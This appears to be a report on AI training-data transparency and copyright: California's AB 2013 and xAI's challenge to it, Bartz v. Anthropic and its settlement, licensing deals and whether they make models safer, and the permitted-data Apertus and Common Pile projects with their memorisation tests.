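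AB 2013 contains no penalty. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the attorney general to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, a general California statute against unlawful business practices. The state's justice department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). As of January, the attorney general had not issued guidance on how detailed a summary must be.

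### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in under 300 words. Anthropic's disclosure is longer. Tyler Johnston quotes and criticises many of its answers in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, synthetic data | Public web data, data from third-party providers, contributions from users who opted in, data generated internally |
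| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video | "Billions of tokens" of text, images and multimedia |
| Period of collection | From about 2018, continuing | Varies by model; Anthropic refers readers to its model and system cards |
| First use | 2021 | No date |
| Aggregate consumer information | "May" be included | "May" be included, to the extent that web pages or acquired datasets contain it |

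Neither company names any data owners. According to Popular AI, xAI also described its data in broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. Johnston finds xAI's disclosure about as vague as the others.

OpenAI's "trillions" agrees with its European entry for GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic's "billions" is almost certainly far too low. Johnston estimates that Anthropic's figure is an understatement by four to six orders of magnitude. Four is plausible, since Reflection AI's Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, but six would mean a corpus about 40 times the size of Beam's.

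In its California disclosure, OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018. Its European entry gives a start date five years earlier, which supports the inference that somebody else collected the oldest pages. OpenAI also tells Californians that it cleans the data with steps to reduce personal information and techniques to improve "performance and accuracy". It does not mention safety there, although it does in its European summary.

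Johnston's main complaint is that Claude seems to have written Anthropic's disclosure. The document has Claude's usual formatting, its title still includes the word "DRAFT", and Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, classified all of it as AI-written. Johnston uses Pangram's claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 to infer a 99.99% chance that he is right. That confuses the share of human-written texts that Pangram flags with the share of flagged texts that humans wrote. The other signs still make his conclusion likely, but an AI-written disclosure could be accurate.

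Johnston's complaints about the content are more serious. The act requires the dates of first use, and Anthropic gave none. Anthropic referred readers to its system cards for the collection period, but Johnston could not find one in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then its latest public model. He also argues that the disclosure leaves out the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned. Anthropic's later European summary for Claude Opus 5 lists physical texts it acquired, which suggests that the company sees no great harm in disclosing them. Johnston's article includes no reply from Anthropic. He leaves it to courts and regulators to decide how vague a disclosure can legally be, and he thinks Anthropic's may still be the best of the three.

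### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 29 December 2025. It makes three constitutional claims.

One of xAI's claims is that the act violates the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. A trade secret can count as property, and xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" in its complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Sokhansanj explains that such a claim depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. The act reaches back to 2022, which helps xAI because developers built some of these datasets before the law existed. But xAI must also show that the act would force it to reveal a real secret, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries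 that seem to reveal none.

The free-speech claim depends largely on which legal test applies. xAI argues that the state is compelling it to speak about how it builds Grok. It asks for strict scrutiny, a test that California could pass only by proving that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, set a test that is much easier for the state to meet. It allows a state to require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and is not unduly burdensome. xAI says *Zauderer* covers only misleading advertising.

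California replies that AB 2013 requires developers to disclose facts that help consumers choose between products. Its lawyers call such disclosures "classic commercial speech" in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). In a supporting brief, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, compares the summaries to ingredient labels and points out that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients when arguing that the data was secret.

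xAI's best precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta*. In that 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against a law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated certain contested kinds of content. The court reasoned that such reports would reveal the companies' opinions as well as their policies. The nonprofit's brief answers that AB 2013 requires only plain facts about a product. That is right for most of the twelve topics. The requirement to explain the purpose of data cleaning comes closer to opinion, at least for a developer that removes text it considers toxic or biased, though nobody would have to take a political position to explain why they removed duplicates.

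xAI's remaining claim is that the act is too vague. The twelve topics follow the words "including, but not limited to", and the act does not define "high-level". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had objected to the open-ended wording in 2024. This claim sits awkwardly beside the one about trade secrets, because if nobody can tell what the act requires, it is hard to prove that it requires a secret. xAI could answer that uncertainty pushes a careful company to reveal too much, but it has already posted a summary in broad terms.

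On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction that would have stopped the state from enforcing the act against xAI during the case. He accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown its datasets or methods to be unusually sensitive compared with its competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". On free speech, Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is harder for the state to satisfy than *Zauderer* but easier than strict scrutiny, and still found that xAI was unlikely to win. The ruling rests on an early record, so xAI could still win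 with evidence about a particular dataset.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports, and the duty to publish remains in effect. Nine days before the argument, the same court had ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. It allowed the state to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. That ruling shows the court is willing to uphold some disclosures and block others, though it doesn't predict how the judges will treat AB 2013.

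The decision could affect laws that deal with safety more directly. Sokhansanj argues that a ruling confining *Zauderer* to misleading advertising would call into question SB 53, California's law on the safety of frontier models, New York's RAISE Act, and many environmental and financial disclosure rules. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. AB 2013 has no such provision. Adding one would weaken xAI's case, but it could give developers an excuse to redact almost everything.

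### How specific a summary can be

In its reply brief, xAI says even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. Whether this is plausible depends on how detailed the account is. Suppose a developer trains a model partly on vehicle repair manuals licensed from three publishers.

Every large developer could write "data from third parties", so neither a rival nor a mechanic who wants to use the model learns anything from that phrase.

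If the developer writes "licensed repair manuals, 1 to 10 billion tokens, collected up to 2024", the mechanic learns that the model was trained on relevant material and may be unreliable on newer vehicles. A rival learns that the developer thought manuals were worth paying for, which the rival could probably have guessed.

If the developer also names the publishers, the mechanic can check whether they cover a particular make, and the people who wrote the manuals can ask about royalties. But the rival also gets a list of suppliers to call. xAI's argument has some force here, especially if few others have thought of the source. The Transparency Coalition's *California's Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor* quotes a supporter of the bill who asked why the industry announces its licensing deals so loudly if training data are such a secret. That is a good reply about the deals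 companies announce, but it doesn't address the ones they keep quiet.

The exact proportions of each source and the settings of each filter would come close to a recipe, and would help the rival far more than the mechanic. AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose them.

The second version seems the best compromise for licensed data. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers about sources are close to "data from third parties", which defeats one of the act's main purposes. Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member who wrote AB 2013, said consumers could use the information to "compare competing systems and services", but knowing that two chatbots both learned from public data doesn't help anyone choose between them.

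In court, California's lawyers answer xAI's trade-secret claim by stressing that the act calls only for high-level descriptions. They justify the act by arguing that the summaries help people compare systems and see where biases might come from. Accepting vaguer summaries would strengthen the state's answer to the trade-secret claim but weaken its justification for the act.

### Safety among the act's purposes

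AB 2013 does not list safety as a purpose, and the legislature's analyses mention it only in passing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that new technologies bring "novel safety concerns", then described the bill as consumer protection. It also cited the discovery of child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public image dataset. The Senate Judiciary Committee raised concerns about bias, false outputs, privacy and copyright.

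After the bill passed the Assembly 75–0 and the Senate 38–0, the Transparency Coalition, a supporter, called it "a significant milestone for AI safety and transparency" in *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*. In court, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argue that the disclosures serve public health, child safety and privacy. The child-safety argument is sound if developers name their datasets, because a parent or researcher could then look up whether anyone had found abuse images in them, which they couldn't do if a developer disclosed only "publicly available data".

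None of these purposes concerns weapons knowledge. Johnston criticises the act for requiring developers to disclose when they first used their datasets, but not whether the data include information about biological weapons or how they filter that information. The closest topic in the act is the ninth, on cleaning. A developer could answer it with "yes, for safety", which would not support any premise of the filtering argument.

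### AB 412 and lists of copyrighted works

A second bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), would require much more detail, but only about copyright. Developers would have to identify and disclose the copyrighted works they used to train generative models. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill in February 2025. It stalled that year, and lawmakers were considering it again in June 2026.

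Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in an article republished by Techdirt that developers cannot compile such lists. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works to check a corpus against. Owners can register some works, such as proprietary software, without depositing a publicly viewable copy. Web pages often carry no reliable information about who owns them, and a forum post may contain a poem whose author never mentions registration. Mullin adds that large companies could hire staff for this work but hobbyists and small nonprofits could not. Amendments have exempted universities and government bodies.

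By Mullin's account, supporters reply that the bill would give creative workers some leverage against large technology companies. That is a reason to want the lists, but it does not show that anyone can make them. Mullin is probably right that no one can make a complete list for the open web. His objection is much weaker for books and archives that a developer bought or licensed, because the developer has invoices and contracts. It is also weaker when an author makes the request. If a novelist supplies the text of a book, the developer only needs to search its corpus, and developers already use software that finds near-copies when they remove duplicates.

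Even a finished list of training data may be wrong. In a copyright case against Meta in September 2026, the plaintiffs pointed out that the company had identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

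## Anthropic's books: piracy, purchase and settlement

A lawsuit can force a developer to reveal much more about its training data than the EU and California laws require. In August 2024 three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic for copying their books without permission. *Bartz v. Anthropic* exposed how the company had built its library, and it ended in a $1.5 billion settlement.

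### From pirate libraries to second-hand books

Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic obtained pirated books in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). In January or February 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, an online collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a larger pirate site. In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Alsup found that the company could have bought books from many places but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

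Anthropic put the files in a central library that it planned to keep forever. Its engineers copied selections from the library into training sets and tested how the number and choice of books affected the models. They came to value well-written books most, because customers wanted Claude to write well. Alsup noted that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books, but would have had to spend more on things like staff writers and computing power.

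Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had persisted, since another large technology company soon licensed books from a major publisher.

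Turvey's team bought printed books in bulk instead. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

### The June 2025 ruling

The US doctrine of fair use allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", which roughly means it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

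Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single purpose, training. Alsup disagreed in his ruling of 23 June 2025. He judged the training separately from the library, and the scanned books in the library separately from the pirated ones.

He held that training Claude on the authors' books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair, even though he assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the books almost word for word. The authors did not accuse Claude of giving users infringing copies, which mattered to his decision. Anthropic had used software to filter the model's output before it reached users.

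Alsup also held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, but on narrower grounds. Anthropic had replaced each paper copy it owned with a digital one that saved space and was easier to search, and it had not passed copies on to anyone else.

Judge Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, records that all four factors counted against fair use. In a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), Alsup also called the piracy of books that are otherwise available "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the pirate immediately uses the copies for training and then discards them. But he added that he did not need to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept pirated books that it never meant to train on again. His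 ruling therefore does not settle whether a company would be liable if it pirated books, trained on them and promptly deleted them.

### The settlement

The authors and Anthropic agreed on settlement terms in August 2025, before a jury could set damages. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). It covers 482,460 works from LibGen and PiLiMi at about $3,000 each. Damages for the same works would have been about $362 million at the usual statutory minimum of $750 per work, and about $72 billion at the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement, far more than Anthropic could have paid at the time.

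The settlement covers far fewer works than the seven million copies downloaded. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifying number and a US copyright registration made within certain time limits. These rules excluded many authors, including some whose publishers never registered their books, but the excluded authors keep their right to sue. By April 2026, rightsholders had claimed 91.3% of the listed works. Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that this leaves roughly $3,127 per claimed work. Authors and publishers split that equally by default if the publishing contract is still in force.

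Anthropic must also destroy the pirated copies of these works, but it does not have to destroy any model. When one class member asked for that, Martínez-Olguín replied that such requests went beyond the settlement. In return, the rightsholders gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying and training. They kept any claims about what its models produce and about its conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards, so the settlement is not a licence for future training.

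In the settlement agreement, Anthropic represents that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training corpus of any language model it released commercially. This seems to conflict with the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), which continues "used to train Claude". Alsup had found that Anthropic trained various models on parts of all three pirate collections. His finding and Anthropic's statement can both be true if the models trained on LibGen and PiLiMi were internal. However, the statement does not mention Books3, and Martínez-Olguín quoted it without making her own finding.

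Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. Rightsholders may wait longer, because the agreement delays their payments until any appeals against the approval end. By early September 2026, Writer Beware had counted three notices of appeal. Two came from law firms that want a share of the fees, and these appeals may not delay the payments. The third, from a class member whose objections include the exclusion of unregistered books, could delay them substantially. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own lawsuits.

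### Discovery as a check

Before a trial in the US, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer the other's questions, a process called discovery. Anthropic's EU summary mentions only physical texts the company acquired, but discovery revealed the names of the pirate libraries, the dates of the downloads, the people responsible and some of their reasons. It also revealed private messages that no disclosure form would have brought out. When PiLiMi, a copy of the pirate site Z-Library, became available, a co-founder told colleagues "[J]ust in time!" and one replied "zlibrary my beloved". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) quotes the exchange.

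A judge can also penalise a company for leaving out evidence. Anthropic gave the authors a spreadsheet showing the composition of the data used to train various models, then took it back in April 2025. When Anthropic asked for a ruling on fair use without putting that information on the record, Alsup held the omission against it. A company that gives a vague answer in its EU summary faces no comparable presumption, although it may eventually be fined.

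But outsiders learned none of this until somebody sued, three and a half years after Mann downloaded Books3. Most of the facts became public about ten months after that, and by then Anthropic had released a series of Claude models. Authors who don't suspect that a company has copied their books have no reason to sue, and few authors could afford to pursue such a case alone.

Much of the evidence also stayed out of public view. Alsup ruled while the two sides were still arguing over the spreadsheet, and they settled two months later. Some filings remained sealed until 21 January 2026, only 19 days before the deadline for leaving the settlement, and two class members complained. Martínez-Olguín answered that the court's public orders gave them enough facts to decide whether to leave. That is fair as far as their money was concerned, but it does not help researchers who want to know what went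 into Claude.

Discovery is limited to the legal dispute, so a copyright case produces little evidence about safety. Judge Alsup recorded that Anthropic could delete a book or a whole category of books while cleaning a training set, which is the ability it would need to remove weapons manuals. The plaintiffs had no reason to ask whether it had removed any, and the ruling contains no evidence on any premise of the argument that filtering makes models safer.

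### Two other rulings on training

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that such training was highly transformative. He ruled for Meta on the training claim, mainly because the authors had produced no useful evidence of harm to the market for their books.

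Chhabria also made clear that better-prepared authors might win. He thought unlicensed training would often be unlawful because of "market dilution", since a model that learns from books can generate endless competing ones. Alsup had given that worry little weight, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a language model can produce far more text than a classroom of children. He seems right about this, though evidence is needed to establish how much AI-written novels reduce sales of human-written ones.

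The judges also differed on piracy. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were used for, while Alsup treated Anthropic's permanent library as a separate use. Chhabria's decision covers only the thirteen authors. It left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them. File-sharing software often uploads pieces of a file during the download.

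The third case went against the developer. Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, each pairing a legal question with several passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions on its Westlaw service. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the case.

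The trial judge found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes and that the use was not fair. Of the four fair-use factors, he decided purpose and market effect for Thomson Reuters and the other two for Ross, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his decision. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for "a highly similar purpose" in the hope of competing directly with Westlaw.

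The Third Circuit's ruling against Ross was the first by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training, but Ross's system retrieved existing passages rather than generating new text. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, identifies two more differences from the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: headnotes are less creative than novels, and Ross competed more directly with the owner of the material. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested in pending AI cases almost immediately.

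*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) presents the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders. Its warning has merit, because Ross lost even though its users saw only court opinions, which nobody owns. A developer therefore cannot rely only on keeping copyrighted text out of its output. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. That objection matters for short summaries of law but would hardly help a company that copied a novel.

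None of the three courts held that all AI training is lawful, or that all of it needs a licence, so developers buy licences partly to reduce the risk of losing a later case.

### What licences cover and cost

Even if courts rule that training is fair use, developers would still have reason to pay publishers for access to archives that crawlers can't reach, a steady supply of new articles or posts, or the right to show their text in a chatbot's answers. Few companies publish what they charge, but some prices are known from deals made in 2024 and 2025.

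| Buyer and seller | What the deal covers | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp | Current and archived journalism, including display in answers | Over $250 million across five years, partly in credits |
| Google and Reddit | Continuing access to users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| Amazon and the New York Times | Training, plus summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa | $20–25 million a year |
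| Microsoft and Informa, owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis | Access to academic content | Over $10 million as an initial fee |
| Microsoft and HarperCollins | Training on selected non-fiction books for three years, if the author agrees | $5,000 per book, split between author and publisher |

The Wall Street Journal reported the prices of the News Corp and New York Times deals, and Reuters reported the price of Reddit's. Informa announced its fee, and authors who received the HarperCollins offer made its terms public. These sums are hard to compare because most deals cover other rights as well as training.

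At the HarperCollins price of $5,000 each, two million books would cost $10 billion, which shows why Anthropic preferred second-hand books. The settlement came to about $3,000 per work, so Anthropic paid less per book for piracy than Microsoft paid for a three-year licence, though Anthropic got no right to use the books in future. If other courts follow Alsup on scanning, developers will have little reason to license any book they can buy in a shop. This doesn't apply to news archives and online discussions, which nobody sells second-hand.

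### Whether a licence makes a model safer

OpenAI and Anthropic do not defend licensing as a safety measure in their EU summaries or in the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. When Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025, Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, presented it as removing a distraction from safety work rather than as part of that work. She said it would "allow us to focus on developing safe AI systems", according to an AFP report in drwebdomain.blog's *Media Roundup & Statements* (2025).

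Other companies come closer to claiming that licensing makes models safer. Adobe advertises its Firefly image generator, which it trained largely on licensed stock images, as "commercially safe", by which it means safe from copyright claims against the customer. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) quotes a Thomson Reuters spokesperson who, after the Third Circuit's ruling, linked respect for copyright to "fiduciary-grade AI solutions". That claim is about reliability, and Thomson Reuters sells the licensed product.

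Researchers have made a more substantial argument about provenance, meaning where data came from and on what terms. In a 2024 paper, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that poorly documented training data make it harder to check authenticity, verify consent and protect privacy. They called for better records, which a licence can help provide by identifying a supplier who can answer questions about the material. But the supplier may not know the answers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the images used to train Adobe's Firefly were AI-generated, some by a rival system, because contributors had uploaded them to Adobe's stock library. A developer can also have good records without a licence. Anthropic downloaded catalogues of titles, authors and book numbers along with its pirated files, so it knew quite well what it had taken.

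Licensing might also make developers more accountable. A publisher with a contract can sue a developer that breaks its terms, without having to discover the copying first. Some class members in *Bartz* asked for new licensing schemes, and one wanted Claude to credit its sources. They were asking for fair treatment as people whose work Anthropic had taken. A contract would protect the public from a dangerous model only if it contained terms about dangerous content, and publishers have little commercial reason to ask for them.

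A licence could also let a publisher withdraw material, for example after discovering that a paper describes a dangerous method too precisely. The developer could then leave the paper out of its next model's training data, but the models it had already trained would not change, just as destroying the pirated files does not change Anthropic's existing models. The developer can also remove any text from a corpus it controls, licensed or not, without a publisher's permission.

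The main objection to treating licensing as a safety measure is that permission does not change the text. Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training* reports that textbook authors accuse Meta of training Llama on their work without permission or payment. Paying all of them would not change Llama's capabilities in chemistry. The objection applies equally to developers who train only on permitted text.

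Licences can even add hazardous knowledge. An academic publisher's paywalled archive may contain detailed papers on pathogens that crawlers could never reach. A developer that licenses the archive without filtering it gives its model specialised knowledge that the open web might not have supplied. Filtering such an archive may also be more effective than filtering web pages, because a model with a search tool can look up a public page that was filtered out of its training data but may not get through the paywall.

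Ross made a security argument in the opposite direction. In a letter to the Third Circuit, described in Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026), it said that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security because the government relies heavily on AI models that need training data. That is a reason to have capable models, but it has no bearing on whether they are safe. Its force also depends on the cost of licences, since a government that needs a model trained on legal summaries could pay to license them.

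A licence could improve safety if the publisher agreed to label hazardous material before handing it over. The publisher's editors know their subjects and could spot a dangerous protocol that a general classifier would miss, which would support the first premise of the filtering argument. The reported terms of the deals above do not require such labelling.

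## Apertus and Common Pile: training only on permitted text

Some developers try to avoid lawsuits like the one against Anthropic by training only on text they have permission to use. The Swiss team behind the Apertus models uses web pages whose owners have not objected. The researchers behind Common Pile, a corpus for training language models, are stricter and accept only text that is in the public domain or that its owner has released under an open licence. Both groups publish their data, so outsiders can check their claims in ways they can't with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

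### Building Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus 1.0 in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., *Apertus*, 2025). Most of the text came from public datasets that others had extracted from Common Crawl pages dating from 2013 to 2024.

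Hardly any website owner had AI crawlers in mind in 2013, so the team applied opt-outs retroactively. In January 2025 it downloaded every robots.txt file it could get from the million English and the million non-English domains that supplied the most text. If a file blocked AI crawlers, the team removed the blocked pages from every year of the corpus. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. If the team could not get a site's robots.txt file, it treated the site's pages as usable.

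To remove personal data, the team used software that looked for text in the format of email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced it with markers. This method does not catch names or home addresses. The team did not use it on code and mathematics because it raised too many false alarms there.

To filter out toxic text, the team trained classifiers in nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language, however toxic or harmless those documents were. The other 1,800 or so languages had no toxicity filter. The classifiers' training labels covered bias, violence and abuse, but not weapons.

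### The Goldfish loss

The team also changed the training objective to limit memorisation. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from its prediction of every token. The Goldfish loss skips about one token in 50:

L = −(1/|G|) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens i in G

Here G is the set of tokens the method keeps, and P is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. A hash of the preceding 50 tokens determines whether each token is skipped, so a repeated passage loses the same tokens every time. If the choice were random, the model would eventually learn every token in the passage. To reproduce the passage, the trained model has to guess the skipped tokens, and a wrong guess tends to cause errors in the text that follows.

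To test this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, in the training data between 1 and 128 times. They gave the model up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens it produced with the original. They measured the longest sequence of tokens that the two texts shared in the same order, gaps allowed, as a fraction of the original's length. This fraction stayed around 0.18 even for passages repeated 128 times, about the same as for passages that were not in the training data. That is strong evidence that Apertus did not memorise the planted text, but the team did not train a second 70-billion-parameter model without the method to check whether the method was the reason.

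The exceptions were 22 of the 10,672 test passages, which scored 0.7 or higher. All 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Copies of these works appear elsewhere in the corpus with slightly different formatting. An extra line break changes the hash, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens hidden in another. The method is therefore weakest for widely copied texts, which could include popular books and news stories.

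### Apertus 1.5

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team continued training the existing models instead of starting again. The smaller model trained on about 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on about 2 trillion, including images and audio for the first time. The team excluded new datasets whose licences forbid commercial use, limit use to research, or require people to share adaptations on the same terms.

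Opt-outs were harder to apply to images. Many image datasets record where a file is stored but not the web page on which it appeared, so the team could not look up the page owner's wishes. One large dataset, MINT-1T, does include page addresses. Removing the sites known to have opted out reduced it by about 2%, while keeping only the sites in the team's robots.txt database would have reduced it by about 96%. The team did not know what the owners of most of those sites wanted, and it treated the lack of a recorded opt-out as permission. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* model card accordingly says that the model respects opt-outs "where possible".

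### Common Pile and its licence checks

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, old books, government documents and video transcripts. They accepted a licence only if it let anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose.

It is often hard to tell whether a licence is genuine. Kandpal and colleagues left out several popular sources because of what they call licence laundering, in which people repost others' work under licences they had no right to grant. For web pages, they searched Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices, then checked by hand the 1,000 domains that supplied the most text. Only 537 passed. A notice at the foot of a page may cover a photograph, for example, rather than the article beside it.

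A licence can also cover a collection without covering its contents. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the EU form for Apertus 1.5, lists the multilingual web dataset FineWeb-2 under the ODC-BY licence. That licence covers the compilers' rights in the database, but they could not license web pages that other people wrote. So most of Apertus's web text is permitted only in the sense that its owners did not opt out, and courts have not settled whether developers need more than that.

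The two projects also differ in their use of synthetic data. Kandpal and colleagues avoid text generated by models trained on unlicensed work, since using it could be another form of laundering. Apertus 1.5 uses synthetic data deliberately, and its web datasets also contain some that was included unintentionally. Xu and colleagues report that the model sometimes generates text naming another company as its developer, and suspect that AI-generated web pages are the cause.

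### How the models perform

Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation. Comma did better on tests of academic knowledge and programming, and worse on tests of everyday common sense. That pattern fits a corpus with plenty of research papers and code but little casual writing.

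This result showed that openly licensed text could produce a useful model, but the Llama models were already about two years old. Apertus 1.5 is a better guide to how models trained only on permitted text compare with others in 2026. The table gives Xu and colleagues' percentage scores for models of similar size before post-training.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
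|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 59.3 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 62.9 | 38.5 | 66.2 | 81.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 59.4 | 33.0 | 67.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 36.1 | 50.5 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76.7 | 58.4 | 87.0 | 93.5 |

Apertus 1.5 beats Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, but is far behind Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The larger Apertus model does worse against its rivals, scoring 43.8% on MMLU-Pro, while a Qwen3.5 model with well under half as many parameters scores 78.0%.

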